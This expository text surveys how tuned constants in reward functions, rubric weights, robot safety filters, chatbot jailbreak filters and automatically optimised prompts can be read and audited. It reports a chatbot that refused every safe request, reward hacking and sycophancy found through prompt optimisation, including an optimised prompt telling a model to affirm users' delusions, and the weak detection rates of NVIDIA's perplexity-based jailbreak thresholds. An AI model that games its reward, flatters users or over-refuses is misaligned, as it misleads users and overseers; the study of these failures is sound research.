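Much the same can happen when a person does the searching. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The paper also studies the consequences in a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. A creature has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

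They trained creatures with 5,196 such reward tables, ten times each, and ranked the tables by how well the creatures did. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the tables again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and 0.04 to 0.12 when they changed the discount factor. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, so changing it can also change which behaviour is best. Changing the learning rate does not, although chance differences among the ten runs also lower the agreement. With four different learning algorithms and 107 tables, the agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

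In the other half of the study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward table, an algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants changed it. For 53%, the highest-scoring behaviour under their final table was wrong in at least one layout of the world.

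One participant assigned rewards of −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1.0 for neither. Each number is a sensible rating of how good that state is. But the creature collects the reward at every step, so it does best to stay by the water and drink indefinitely for 0.3 a step, without risking the walk to the food. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by rating states this way. They could have given genuine reasons for their numbers, but the numbers still specified the wrong task.

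Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. They counted a final table as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was low, at 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or an average of 4 of the 200 steps in each episode. Some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a table that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for a table that scored 1,031.

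They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. The version that states the task can then stay readable no matter how much someone tunes the other.

### Two reward tables with the same best behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed exactly how far two such versions can safely differ. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Whenever the system moves from s to a next state s′, add

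```
γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. The best behaviour stays the same whatever potentials one chooses.

Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In table A, the robot earns a reward only for staying in the room. Table B adds potential-based shaping to table A, with a potential of 0 for the hall and −20 for the room.

| Move | Table A | Table B |
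|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the room | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18 |
| Stay in the room | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 3 |
| Leave the room | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 20 = 20 |

Under both tables, the best behaviour is to enter the room and stay. Someone reading table B would think that the designer wanted the robot out of the room, since leaving earns by far the largest reward and entering is heavily penalised. But under table B, staying for ever earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. Leaving earns 20 at once, but the robot is then penalised for coming back, so the best total for a plan that starts by leaving is 28.1. Under table A, the same two plans earn 10 and 8.1. From the hall, entering and staying is worth 9 under both tables, and never entering is worth 0.

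The totals in table B are higher by exactly 20 for every plan that starts in the room, because the additions cancel along the way. Over three states they come to

```
γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + ...
```

where γΦ(s1) appears once with each sign, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s0) remains, and the robot can't change where it started.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change other than potential-based shaping, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a different behaviour best in some environment. AutoRL's reward for clearance is not potential-based, because its total depends on where the robot spends its time.

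Tables A and B can still train differently. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is. Training can take much less time with good initial estimates than with bad ones. A search that keeps whatever trains best will therefore choose weights that reflect both what the system should do and what helps this learner find it. A reader can't separate the two by looking at one weight at a time.

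### What the list of terms still shows

A defender of written rewards can concede that the weights are illegible and still argue that the list of criteria is informative. Even if −0.120 means nothing, the entry for collisions shows that somebody thought about them, and a reader can tell that any criterion missing from the list isn't directly rewarded. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such list to read.

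In the OpenAI project, the first chatbot trained on the human safety labels refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues discovered this after training and had to repair the data, whereas a written rule that penalises needless refusals can be read before training begins.

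But their list is incomplete, because the total also includes the helpfulness score, which may reward things that no proposition mentions. They also tested using only the written rules to score the safety prompts. This gave an F1 of 92.7, compared with 94.1 when the helpfulness score was included, each with a statistical error of about 1 point. For this task, a reward with no hidden part on the safety prompts would have performed almost as well.

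The list of reward terms also poorly predicts what the trained system will do. Chiang and colleagues' path-following robot drove smoothly forwards even though its reward had no term for turning, while a robot trained with hand-chosen settings kept twirling between forward and reverse.

### Rubrics with learned or searched weights

Since 2025, long lists of criteria called rubrics have become a common way to train language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as writing or giving advice. A language model judges each criterion, and the reward is again a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this sum as "interpretable, controllable".

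Some results support the view that the list of criteria matters more than the weights. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 43.5 with equal weights and to 43.3 with weights chosen by GPT-4o. On two larger models, GPT-4o's weights beat equal weights by less than a point. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) found a bigger effect when a language model compared the criteria two at a time and corrected inconsistent answers. The resulting weights predicted which of two answers was preferred up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. A reader can also check the comparisons behind these weights, though a model may not know enough about a subject such as medicine to make them well.

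In other rubrics, a weight reflects something other than importance. Huang and colleagues' method recalculates the weights during training, multiplying each starting weight by roughly the square of the share of the criterion that is still unmet. If the model meets one criterion to 90% and another to 40%, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so the second criterion's weight grows 36-fold relative to the first's. The method arrived at nearly the same distribution whether it started from equal weights or from GPT-4o's, and it scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher on average than the best fixed weighting. Each weight has a clear reason because people wrote the formula, but the final weights reflect the model's weaknesses rather than the priority of each criterion.

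*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the points assigned to a criterion show how much it should count, but not how well it distinguishes the answers being scored. The paper replaces the points with two numbers per criterion, one for its difficulty and one for how well it separates good answers from bad ones. This avoids the problem with MYCIN's 0.4, which mixed two meanings in one number. However, a neural network predicts both numbers from the text, so it is clearer what each number means than why it has the value it does.

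*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses a true black-box search to set the weights on criteria that predict how well a coding agent will do before it has finished a long task. The search tries every allowed weight for one criterion at a time, keeps the one that scores best, and cycles through the criteria until no weight changes. On pairs of attempts set aside for testing, it raised accuracy at picking the more successful attempt from 66.4%, with weights assigned by a model, to 72.9%. Those pairs share attempts with the pairs used in the search, so the gain on entirely new attempts may be smaller. An engineer who kept the original weights, which at least came from a judgement of importance, would lose up to 6.5 percentage points of accuracy.

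A criterion's name can be misleading, and so can its weight. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests whether a judge still gives credit for a criterion after the experimenters remove the evidence that the criterion requires. If the judge does, the model in training can earn the reward without doing what the criterion describes.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on editing. The team turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments with three open models. Each model graded a set of answers on these criteria and also ranked the answers by the constitution as a whole. The team then fitted weights for the criteria to about 800 rankings per model. For one model, Gemma, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages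 it.

Nobody could have spotted that by reading the parameters of a neural reward model. The positive sign doesn't prove that Gemma favoured flattery as such, because the fit can divide weight arbitrarily among overlapping criteria, but the repair didn't depend on the cause. Gaebler and colleagues added equal penalties for bending towards the user's opinion and away from it, then retrained the models. All three then gave more similar ratings to the same text whether the user claimed to like or dislike it, even for a kind of text left out of training.

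Other edits also had predictable effects, though not always isolated ones. Changing the weights on conservative and liberal arguments shifted the models' political lean but hardly affected how harmful their answers were. Raising the weights on helpfulness made answers to risky requests both more helpful and more harmful. These models learned from the best answers in a fixed collection, with one training run per setting. A model that writes its own answers to raise the reward has more chances to exploit a flaw in it, and optimised prompts have exploited flaws in other rewards.

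Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which good behaviours could only have weights of zero or more and bad ones zero or less, with the two criteria for political argument left unconstrained. The results were similar. The size of each weight still depends on the rankings, but for the other 87 criteria a reader knows before the fit whether the reward can only encourage a behaviour or only discourage it.

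## Safety filters with tuned thresholds

A penalty in a reward function can teach a robot to avoid collisions, but it doesn't block unsafe commands after training. A safety filter checks each command while the robot is running and changes or blocks those that break a rule. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) compared the two on a simulated robot among 20 moving obstacles. The robot collided in 19.4% of 500 runs without either. A penalty based on the safety rule lowered this to 15.6%, and a filter that enforced the rule lowered it to 10.8%.

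Chatbots also have safety filters, which check messages instead of movements. Like robot filters, they contain constants that a person or a search has to set. Some robot filters have a mathematical guarantee that tuning within a known range can't break, but a typical threshold in a chatbot filter has no such guarantee.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many robot filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which measures how far the robot is from danger. It is positive in the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command only if

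```
dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0
```

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all.

Multiplying the condition by e^(αt), which is always positive, makes its left side the rate of change of e^(αt)·h, so this product never decreases. Therefore h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which shrinks over time but never reaches zero, so the robot stays safe.

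Suppose a robot moves along a line and must not pass the 10-metre mark. The filter controls its speed u directly, so dx/dt = u, and the barrier function is h = 10 − x. Then dh/dt is −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − x):

```
speed_limit = alpha * (10 - x)
speed       = min(requested_speed, speed_limit)
```

At x = 8, the limit is 1 metre per second with α = 0.5 and 10 metres per second with α = 5. The robot never passes the mark with either setting, provided the filter recalculates the limit continuously. α affects only how late the robot slows down. A reader who knew nothing about the tuning could still predict that the robot would stay behind the mark, whatever positive α the search chose.

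### Slow updates and weak brakes

Real filters recalculate the command at intervals and hold it constant in between. The table shows what happens with updates every 0.5 seconds if the robot starts at 8 metres and always requests more speed than the filter allows.

| α | α × step | First speed limit | Position after 1, 2 and 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 8.5, 8.88, 9.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10, 10, 10 |
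| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 11, 9.5, 10.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 13, 5.5, 16.75 |

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − α × step. If α × step is at most 1, the distance never becomes negative and the guarantee still holds. Above 1, the robot overshoots, and above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

The two lines of code don't show this limit, because the update interval is set elsewhere. With α = 5 and updates every 0.1 seconds, the product is 0.5 and the filter is safe. An engineer who slowed the updates to every 0.5 seconds to save computing power would break the guarantee without changing the filter.

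Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the condition only at update times does not ensure safety, and they prove stricter conditions that do. One lets the margin shrink per step by at most a fraction γ (between 0 and 1) of its value, minus an allowance for changes in dh/dt during the step. The robot on the line moves at constant speed within each step, so the allowance is zero and the condition reduces to α × step ≤ 1. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations instead, and proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe region if the error from holding commands is small enough.

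*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Bosch with a setting s, limited by definition to values between 0 and 1. This setting is the largest share of the safety margin that the system may use up in one step. For the robot on the line, s equals α × step. The guarantee holds for every allowed s, as long as the system is linear and the engineers have computed a region from which it can always stay within its limits. On a test bench, the team tried values from 0.2 to 1 on an electric motor whose currents had to stay within limits. Lower values produced earlier and smoother corrections.

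This constant's name stays accurate however someone tunes it, but a reader also needs to know the length of a step. The motor's filter updates every 150 microseconds, so with s = 0.2 the motor can use up 89% of its margin in 1.5 milliseconds. In a car-steering simulation with 50-millisecond steps, with s = 0.05 the car can use up 40% of its margin in half a second.

A robot with momentum is harder to protect because it can't change speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. With α = 5, the simple filter still allows that speed 2 metres from the mark. With α = 0.5, it allows 1 metre per second at the same distance, and the robot can stop within 10 centimetres.

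Kim measured this effect with simulated robots that had the same braking limit, using a version of the barrier condition designed for systems with momentum. The robots crossed a 10-by-10-metre area with ten obstacles, in 100 trials for each combination of top speed and gain. (The gain plays the role of α.)

| Gain | Collisions, depending on top speed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0–33% |
| 4 | 17–68% |
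| 5 | 50–82% |

The updates came every 0.01 seconds, so α × step was at most 0.05 and slow updates weren't the problem. Robots without momentum never collided at any of these gains. Even a crude rule that only checked the next position kept them safe, so success with such robots is weak evidence for a filter. Kim also warns that zero collisions in a test don't prove a setting valid. A search that raised the gain until simulated robots began to collide would therefore find a setting that passed its tests, which is much weaker than the guarantee.

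### Automatic tuning of barrier filters

*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tunes barrier filters with a black-box search. In one simulation, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright without moving more than 3 metres from the centre. The search minimises a cost that adds up the distance from the target state and the effort used. With both filter constants, α and μ, set to 1.0 by hand, the cost was 25.74. After 40 trials, the search found α = 0.3 and μ = 7.7, which lowered the cost by 13%.

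A reader might conclude that the filter needs a small α and a large μ, but swapping the two values would change nothing. Written out, the filter's condition is

```
(second derivative of h) + (α + μ)·dh/dt + α·μ·h ≥ 0
```

and it depends only on the sum and the product of the two constants. As with the two link counts in the message filter, the score cannot determine which constant should have which value.

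The search is also meant to avoid trying unsafe settings. When it tuned five constants for the cart, all of its trials were feasible, meaning that the filter could always find a permitted command and the run finished in time. Only 55% of trials were feasible with random search and 89% with an evolutionary search. In a simulation of cruise control, 90% of the search's trials were feasible, compared with 12% for random search and 67% for the evolutionary search. Wang and colleagues state that each trial is feasible with high probability, but this doesn't follow from the rule as printed, which tests the favourable end of the predicted range rather than the cautious end. The printed rule may contain a sign error.

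*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault. A filter can stop a robot permanently at the edge of an obstacle, because every command towards the goal would bring it closer to the obstacle. The method uses gradients to tune α together with the robot's underlying controller and the weights that determine how the filter alters a command. In continuous time, the filter protects the safe region for every positive α. Extra constraints ensure that the controller would still bring the robot to the goal if there were no obstacles.

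The objective measures only how close the robot gets to its goal and how soon, and has no term for collisions. Before tuning, a course with five obstacles had three places that trapped nearby robots. After tuning, every simulated robot reached the goal without a collision. However, the method sets only a lower limit on α. The simulation used 0.02-second steps, so by the rule for the robot on the line, the guarantee would fail if α rose above 50.

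In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025), the constants change while the robot is moving. At each update, neural networks predict how safe and how fast the robot would be over the next short period under many candidate settings. The method discards candidates that look risky or unfamiliar and picks the fastest of the rest. Kim and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if every chosen setting is valid until the next update, but the networks only estimate whether it is, so relying on the proof means trusting their predictions. There is no fixed constant to explain, though a log could record why the method chose each setting.

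Engineers must repeat the proofs about short driving programs after every retuning, whereas a barrier guarantee covers every value of the tuned constant within its range. The guarantee still depends on facts outside the constant, such as the update interval and braking strength. Kim calls a safety argument tautological if it simply assumes that a safe command always exists.

### Two thresholds for chatbot messages

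NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chip company NVIDIA, puts checks around a chatbot. Two of them look for jailbreak attempts, messages meant to make the chatbot ignore its safety rules. Both use *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and random characters have high perplexity. With the default thresholds, the rules are:

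```
if length / perplexity > 89.79:
    flag the message
if perplexity of the beginning or the end > 1845.65:
    flag the message
```

Anyone with the same language model can trace a decision, but the purpose of each rule is easier to misunderstand. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity. That fits the second rule, but the first flags messages whose perplexity is low for their length, so a reader relying on this explanation would expect the first rule to do the opposite.

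According to NVIDIA, the threshold of 89.79 is the average length-to-perplexity ratio of the jailbreaks in a collection of public datasets, and the threshold of 1845.65 is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 automatically generated attacks. Neither came from a search. Few constants in the earlier sections have such a clear origin, and someone with the data could recalculate both thresholds in minutes.

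But knowing where a number came from doesn't explain why it is a good threshold. A few jailbreaks with very high ratios, up to 1,380, pull the average well above the median of 47. The first rule therefore detects only 31.19% of the jailbreaks, and it wrongly flags 7.44% of the other messages. The threshold was derived without weighing missed attacks against wrongly blocked users. SpamAssassin's scores are much harder to explain one by one, but its file at least records how many false alarms its developers were aiming for.

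The second rule detects 49 of the 50 generated attacks and falsely flags 0.04% of harmless messages. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest value among those 50 attacks, so the rule necessarily detects 49 of them. That result is therefore not evidence of how many new attacks the rule would detect.

Raising a threshold never increases the number of flagged messages, whatever value a search chooses, so a reader can predict which way a change could move that number. But no threshold guarantees that the filter will stop a harmful message or let a harmless one through.

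### The same threshold on different traffic

The effect of a threshold also depends on how common jailbreak attempts are. The table applies the first rule's published rates to 10,000 messages with different shares of jailbreak attempts.

| Share of jailbreak attempts | Attempts flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,560 | 372 | 81% |
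| 10% | 312 | 670 | 32% |
| 1% | 31 | 737 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 743 | 0.4% |

A team that tested the rule on equal numbers of attempts and harmless messages would find about four in five flags correct. If 1% of the messages in real use were attempts, 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong, even with the same code, threshold and error rates. A reader could therefore trace every flag correctly without knowing how likely it was to be right.

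Even the second rule, with its very low rate of false alarms, has this problem. If one message in 10,000 were an attack of the kind it detects, and the rule caught 98% of them, about 80% of its flags would still be false alarms.

The error rates can also change. NVIDIA intends both rules for English text and warns that they raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Suppose a company moves the first rule from a general chatbot to a programming assistant, and the false-alarm rate triples to 22.3%. If 1% of messages were attempts, the rule would flag about 2,210 harmless messages in every 10,000 messages, and only 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

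An operator can check for both changes by having people label a random sample of recent messages, including some that the rule let through. The labels would give the current error rates and the share of attempts, which no one can work out from 89.79.

### Promptimizer and edits that users approve

The thresholds are simple numbers without a clear meaning. Other content filters consist of sentences that a language model applies to each message, and a search can change the sentences. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool that makes such a search easier for users to follow and control.

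A user's filter has an overall description, a list of rubrics for what to catch, another for what to leave alone, and up to four examples. The user starts with a rough description and labels 20 comments, mostly ones on which the model gave inconsistent answers. When the filter later makes mistakes, a language model generates a possible explanation for each one, and the tool groups similar explanations. It then proposes edits, each adding or changing only one rubric. It tests the edits on the labelled comments and shows the user the best ones, with the number of mistakes each would fix or introduce. The user decides which to accept.

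Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, compared this with ProTeGi, an automatic prompt optimiser of the kind described in the next section. They made filters for political hate speech or for comments about food culture. Both methods improved the same starting filter over three rounds. Each participant then labelled 100 more comments as a test.

| After three rounds | Promptimizer | Automatic optimiser |
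|---|---|---|
| Share of caught comments that the user wanted caught | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| Share of wanted comments that the filter caught | 59.9% | 59.8% |

The two methods performed about equally well, and both missed two in five of the comments that users wanted to catch. (The paper's F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.749 are too high for these percentages. Its F1 and accuracy columns appear to be swapped.) Limiting the search to single readable edits therefore made little or no measurable difference to performance in this small test.

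All 16 participants preferred Promptimizer, though they found it fairly demanding. They rated its edits as easier to understand and more effective than the automatic ones, but the test did not confirm that they were more effective. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang suggest that a few memorable examples or the participants' own effort may have influenced that impression. The ratings show that people felt they understood their filters, but nobody tested whether they could predict what a filter would do with a new comment.

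In a three-week field study, ten YouTube creators used Puffin, a tool that implements the method, to make 41 filters. Twenty-three were for moderation, such as removing spam or personal attacks, and 18 were for finding useful comments, such as ideas for videos. Six of the ten wanted to keep using the tool. They wanted more control over filters that removed comments from their channels than over filters that only sorted comments for their own reading.

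The creators also found that some clearly worded filters didn't behave as written. One was meant to select comments that referred to something in the video, and another to remove comments that were irrelevant to it. Neither worked well, because Puffin gave the model the comment but not the video. A third creator's filter for personal attacks caught insults that two commenters had aimed at each other, because it didn't have the surrounding conversation. Rewording the rubrics couldn't have supplied the missing information. A reader can find this fault by checking which inputs the filter receives, but will probably miss it if they read only the rubrics.

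Every edit the search proposes changes one rubric, and the user sees it before it takes effect. This protects the text and the user's control over it, but doesn't limit how the language model will interpret a new sentence. Counting the mistakes an edit fixes and introduces on a small set of labelled comments gives some indication of its effect, whereas someone who changes α in the robot filter can calculate the new speed limit in advance.

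Promptimizer better preserves the reasons for changes. If a user picks one mistake and explains why it was wrong, a later reader can examine that explanation to see why the rubric changed. Users can also correct the objective during the search. One participant decided that the filter should have left alone a comment he had labelled "catch", so he changed the label. The automatic optimiser would have kept fitting the filter to the outdated label.

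### What an auditor needs besides the code

An auditor can check the filter for the robot on the line without knowing what the search optimized. The auditor needs only the update interval and α to test whether their product is at most 1. If the robot has momentum, the auditor also needs its braking limits and an argument that a safe command always exists.

The data matters much more for the chatbot thresholds. NVIDIA's reference page names the datasets and gives the error rates, but this information isn't stored with the thresholds themselves. NVIDIA's code reference lists the two values, 89.79 and 1845.65, only as defaults. NVIDIA's set-up guide, *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, tells operators to copy both into a configuration file and says they were derived from "a combination of malicious and benign prompts". According to the reference page, both values were calculated from malicious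 prompts alone, and the benign ones were used to measure false alarms. An auditor who received only the configuration file would have neither account, and would still need a labelled sample of the operator's own traffic.

A Promptimizer filter is easy to read, but auditing it requires the user's current labels and the history of accepted edits. An auditor with only the original labels would count some of the user's later corrections as errors. The auditor also needs to know which language model applied the rubrics. Puffin used a GPT-4 model from 2023, and a newer model could sort the same comments differently even if the filter's text stayed the same.

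## Prompts rewritten by automatic search

Unlike Promptimizer, most prompt optimisers change a prompt's wording without asking anyone, and keep a new version if it scores better. The tuned "constant" is a piece of text, and how much a reader can learn from it depends on how the search produces candidates. Some searches swap *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and can end with strings that mean nothing to a person. In others, a language model writes each candidate as ordinary instructions.

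In both cases the test of trace is harder to pass than it was for the rules and formulas in earlier sections, because nobody can follow a language model step by step from its prompt to its answer. The prompt shows the model's instructions, but the reader has to find out separately what the model does with them.

### Prompts that work but make no sense

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, study token search in a simple setting. They start with an answer a, such as "Sebastian Vettel", and look for a question q that makes a language model give it. The usual method is to minimise

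```
-log P(a | q)
```

which is small when the model is likely to give the answer. One such method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to pick promising tokens, tries them out, and keeps the best. (It needs access to the model's internals, so it is not strictly black-box search.) For Vettel, it found a string that begins "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION roli Batman", and the model duly named Vettel.

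The search had done exactly what the formula asked. Many strings lead to the same answer, few of them are English, and the score gives no reason to prefer the English ones. Nando Tezoh and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. It resembles the two link counts in the message filter, where the score could not tell the weights (3, 1) from (5, −1). Their remedy is to add a term for how natural the question is:

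```
-log P(a | q) - log P(q)
```

Here P(q) is the probability that the model assigns to the question as a piece of text. Suppose a readable question of ten tokens produces the answer with probability 0.6, and a nonsense string of ten tokens produces it with probability 0.9. The first term is 0.5 for the question and 0.1 for the nonsense string, so the nonsense string does better on that term. But if each token of the question has a probability of about 1 in 10, and each token of the nonsense string about 1 in 100,000, the second term adds 23 to the question's total and 115 to the nonsense string's.

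The BayesPrompt search replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two at a time, drawing new tokens from a language model's predictions. It usually rejects changes that make the total worse, but sometimes accepts one to avoid getting stuck. It starts with a fluent question from a second model, which the team trained to generate questions from answers.

A language model judged BayesPrompt's question the most plausible for 329 of 371 question-and-answer pairs, against 23, 13 and 6 for three versions of token search. BayesPrompt's grammar scores were mostly between 0.9 and 1.0, while those of the other methods peaked between 0.4 and 0.5. The comparison favors BayesPrompt because the other methods started from random tokens. One of them also used the P(q) term, and from a random start it still produced "how didevite coach game of mous instruments of change". When it started from a fluent question,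 it came close to BayesPrompt on naturalness and the probability of the answer. So the extra term isn't enough by itself, and the search also needs to start near natural text.

A readable question may also be the wrong one. The original question asked what the two sides in the First World War were called, but BayesPrompt found "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France". The formula allows this because cutting the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.06 adds 2.3 to the total, and making one token of the question ten times more probable subtracts 2.3. Nando Tezoh and colleagues used a model with only a billion parameters, and a larger one might recover the original questions better.

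### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, avoid nonsense in a different way, by having a language model write every candidate. Their method tunes the prompts in a program that calls a language model one or more times, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In outline:

```
put the starting prompt in the pool and score it on the validation tasks
repeat until the budget runs out:
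    pick a prompt from the pool
    run it on a small batch of training tasks
    show a language model the prompt, the runs, the scores and any comments
    have it work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt
    run the revised prompt on the same batch
    if it scores better:
        score it on the validation tasks and add it to the pool
return the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks
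```

The comments can be anything the scoring process produces besides a number, such as a compiler error message. If the program contains several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn. It can also merge two prompts from the pool.

The rule for picking a prompt to revise is unusual. GEPA finds the prompts that are best on at least one validation task, removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and draws from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Suppose the pool holds three prompts:

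| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 75% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 25% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0% |

Prompt B has the lowest average, but it contains something that helps with task 4, so the rule keeps it available for revision. Prompt C is not the best on any task, so GEPA will not revise it, although it would be the final result if the search stopped now.

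One program answers questions that need two rounds of document search. Its prompt for the second round began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into a page of advice on finding what the first round had missed. If the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the advice is to search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That example probably comes from a training question, whereas a tuned number like 0.413 contains no such clue to the data behind it.

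GEPA's optimiser model, unlike a black-box search over numbers, reads the current prompt and the record of the runs, so its revisions look like something a person might write. But GEPA still selects revisions only by their scores, so a prompt can keep a false sentence that improves the score, or a useless one that was added in the same revision as a useful one.

Over six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues report scores 6 points higher on average than those of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the program. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found no such gain with a different optimiser that also rewrites prompts based on the mistakes they produce. Over six datasets, the rewritten prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%, compared with 74.5% for the plain prompts they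 started from. Someone who read only the revisions would have expected an improvement, because each one responded to real errors.

### Three tasks with a loophole in the reward

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, asked whether an optimised prompt reveals unwanted behaviour the search has learned. They built three tasks, each with a loophole in its reward.

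| Task | What the model should do | What raises the reward instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions correctly | Choosing the wrong answer that a hint points to, in the half of the questions that have a hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond sensibly to people with delusional ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link two words through set phrases, then criticise its own answer | Leaving out the criticism, because the grader reads it and may reject a link |

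There are six kinds of hint, including a black square beside one option and a snippet of code that appears to check the answer. In the second task, a summary of past conversations shows whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it, and the reward is sensible in conversations with sceptical users.

GEPA optimised the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, carried out the tasks, and three stronger models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, served in turn as the optimiser. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. This changes the model's weights and leaves no instructions to read, so a person can read only the reasoning the model writes before each answer.

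Many of the optimised prompts described the loophole openly. One for the black-square hint told the model to choose the marked option and added, "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." The model then followed the hint every time it had the chance. The best prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to assure believers that their intuition was correct, citing quantum physics, and to tell sceptics that there was no credible evidence for their idea. With this prompt, the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of the trusting users.

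### How often the text stated the exploit

For cases in which a model had used the loophole, Biddulph and Carroll had a language model judge whether the system prompt (for GEPA) or the written reasoning (for reinforcement learning) stated the strategy. Among models that used the loophole often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the reasoning did in all three tasks.

The contrast was greatest in Word Chain. Among models that exploited the reward in more than 60% of cases, the strategy appeared explicitly in the reasoning about 1% of the time. It appeared explicitly in the prompts 93% of the time when the optimiser was instructed to look for exploits, and 32% of the time when it wasn't. This matters because three of the four versions of GEPA in the study included that instruction. In Hinted MMLU, the instruction made almost no difference to how often the exploit appeared explicitly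 in the prompts. In each of the other two tasks, only one run without the instruction exploited the reward in more than 60% of cases, so those tasks provide little evidence about ordinary prompt optimisation.

Two people checked the judges by labelling 120 items each. The judges agreed with them on 88% of labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, disagreed with the original one on 4% of prompts but on 18% of reasoning samples. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may repeat a hint and then follow it without saying that the hint was the reason. For Targeted Sycophancy, Biddulph and Carroll estimate that the second judge would raise the rate for the most exploitative reinforcement-learning models from 45% to about 75%, which is still below the rate for prompts.

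They also chose loopholes that a model can use without written reasoning, because they expected prompts to have the advantage there. A complicated exploit in a programming task usually leaves signs in the reasoning too, so on such tasks they expect prompts to be about as readable as reasoning, though not necessarily more so.

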